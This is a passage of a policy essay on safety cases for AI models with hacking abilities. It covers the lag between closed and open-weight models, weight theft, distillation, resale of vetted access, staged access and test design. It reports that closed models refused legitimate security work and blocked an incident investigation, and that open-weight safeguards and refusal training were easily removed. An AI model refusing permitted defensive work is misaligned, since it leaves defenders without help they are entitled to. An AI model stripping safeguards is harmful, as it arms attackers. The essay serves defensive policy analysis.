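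Closed developers hold models back too, which makes the measured lag hard to interpret. OpenAI delayed Astra's release after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) recounts. If open-weight models match a closed model L months after its developer finishes it, but the developer waits h months before giving defenders access, the defenders get only

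time to prepare = L − h

If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis supposed, GLM-5.3 followed six to seven months later. Glasswing's partners got access to Mythos in April, about five months before GLM-5.3. Defenders who had to wait for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in early June, had about three months or less. Many of them also found that frontier models refused legitimate security work. Holding a model back reduces its misuse, but it also leaves defenders less time to prepare if they have to wait too.

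### Theft, copying, resale and cheaper training

The assumption that dangerous capabilities stay with closed models could become false in a day if thieves copied a model's weights. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equivalent to SL4, a level the research institute RAND designed to stop most operations by the world's leading state hackers. Anthropic's own plan commits it only to matching or exceeding its existing standard. A 2025 revision of that standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, but a thief who posted them online would give X to anyone with suitable hardware.

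Competitors can distill a closed model, which means training their own model on its outputs, without breaking into the developer's systems. Restricting who can use a capability should slow distillation as well as direct misuse, since competitors can't train on outputs they can't get. If a model is generally released with good safeguards against hacking, competitors can still distill the planning and coding skills that hacking requires.

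Someone can also sell access to a closed model to people the developer hasn't approved. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an access programme for approved defenders. On an internal test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards completed 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the more trusted of the programme's two tiers, completed 95.0%. An approved account is therefore very valuable to a criminal. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and, since September, has required physical security keys for individual accounts. The keys make accounts harder to steal, but they do less to stop an approved customer from using the model on someone else's behalf.

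Even perfect security would only delay the spread of a capability, because the cost of building it falls. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If a competitor has k times less computing than the leader and gets the benefit of the same improvements, it reaches the leader's present level after

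months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln 6

A competitor with half the computing power would need 4.6 months, one with a quarter 9.3 months and one with a tenth 15.4 months. These figures are rough because a competitor may not learn of every improvement, which would lengthen the delay, or may buy more hardware or use distillation, which would shorten it. But under any plausible figure, a safety case cannot assume that X will stay closed indefinitely.

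### Staged access and adaptation buffers

Supporters of the temporary form can accept all of this and still argue that a delay of a few months is useful. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argued that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast that trying to keep it from spreading will either fail or require very intrusive controls, and that society should instead use the buffer to make itself harder to harm.

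Staged access is the main way of doing this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations first. OpenAI's programme has two tiers: most defenders start with general models that have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and those who do authorized attacks or exploit research can apply for specialized models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google. Once a flaw is repaired, later open-weight models can't exploit it on updated machines.

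Staged access has limited reach. About 50 partners can protect software that billions of people use, but they can't reconfigure a hospital's network. The August letter therefore asks governments to pay for defence at essential services and to speed up their access to capable models. A developer that relies on staged access in a safety case would need evidence that the protection reached the targets named in step 3, and a count of flaws found doesn't provide it.

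Open-weight developers can stage their releases too, as Z.ai did with a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. The delay allowed some urgent repairs, and it is more than most open-weight developers have done. But two weeks is much shorter than almost any realistic D, and the extra work on safeguards achieved little, since testers later defeated them with simple methods.

AISI notes that monitoring, filters and bans require control over access, so they stop working once a model's weights are public. Refusal training remains in the published model, but someone with the weights can often reverse it easily, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because the model then has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock. This works better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can omit papers on dangerous viruses without much harm to the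 model's other abilities, while the skills for exploiting a bug are largely the same as those for fixing one. AISI thinks that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

### The case for open release

A safety case that counts only the misuse of open-weight models leaves out what they contribute to defence. AISI notes that users can run these models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear. It adds that researchers can study the weights directly, which some of its safety work requires.

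Defenders need a model they can rely on in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in after safeguards on closed models blocked the work. Customers can also lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, as with the American export controls on Mythos-class models. Z.ai argues that a world with open attack surfaces must also have "an open shield". A small company that would never qualify for Glasswing can already use GLM-5.3 to search its own code for vulnerabilities.

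The argument is strongest for defenders who have time and skill but no access to closed models. It is weaker for organizations that can't act on the flaws a model finds, because publishing the weights immediately helps their attackers but gives these organizations little they can use. Z.ai also concedes that it can't control how people modify or use the model after release. Unlike closed developers, open-weight developers can't withdraw a model if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

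All the parties have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they gain if governments restrict open ones or if a marginal argument lets them release a product with cheaper safeguards. Z.ai and Moonshot gain users by publishing weights and would lose them under restrictions. Google sells closed models and also publishes the open-weight Gemma series, and its framework lets it accept weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Many security companies would profit from the surge in defence that they recommend. The parties' claims may still be true, but these interests are a reason to prefer measurements by bodies such as AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, though they belong to governments with an interest in their countries' industries.

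### What a sound case would contain

A usable premise names one capability, one target and a date. An example is that, on 5 December 2026, no open-weight model can take over a fully updated Chrome browser from a web page, without human help, in 5% or more of 48-hour attempts. This premise is narrow, but a test could refute it, and it clearly doesn't cover attacks on old browsers or weak company networks. The developer would need a different argument for those.

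The test has to give the best available open-weight models a long-horizon task on the real target or a close copy. Exam questions about browser security wouldn't be enough, and neither would a small number of failures. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence. To put the rate below 5%, testers need 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each attempt cost as much as one of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks, about $1,000, the whole test would cost about $59,000, which is less than Ament and colleagues spent on their unsuccessful attempts against Chrome.

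Elicitation should be as strong as a capable attacker's. OpenAI's framework sets a good standard for its own models. Testers use a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds, and they train it further if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that relies on another developer's open-weight model being weak should test that model just as hard. AISI didn't do this with GLM-5.2, so its estimates of the lag could be too long for a safety case.

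The burden of proof is reversed for a marginal case because the developer benefits if the open-weight model looks strong. The developer should therefore have to show that the open-weight model completes the dangerous task at a cost and success rate similar to those of the developer's own model. Both models should be tested on the same targets and under the same limits, with the strongest elicitation used on the closed one. Partial credit on a benchmark isn't enough, since Kimi K3 earned some on ExploitBench without completing any exploits.

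A safety margin allows for what the test missed. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels so it can respond before a model reaches them. A developer could do the same for other companies' models. In the Chrome example, it would treat an open-weight model that got through all but the last layer of the browser's protection as having reached the danger level. The margin should be wider where progress comes in jumps, as it did in April.

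A safety case's expiry date should be based on the shortest plausible lag between closed and open models, rather than the average. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after GPT-5.5. If the next capability could reach open models as fast, and a developer needs a month to retest and strengthen its safeguards, the case should expire two months after a closed model first shows the capability. For Mythos Preview that would have been 7 June, well before Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and six months is longer than the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

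Some events should force a review before the expiry date. Anthropic's policy requires extra reports between the regular ones when it deploys or develops a much more capable model. A case that depends on the closed-only premise also needs triggers outside the company, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model, a theft of weights or a sharp fall in the cost of an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro's release on 4 November would have been such a trigger. The case should also state what the developer will do if the review finds the premise has failed. The developer can change the safeguards on its own model but can't withdraw anyone else's, so most of the plan has to be about warning and protecting the likely targets.
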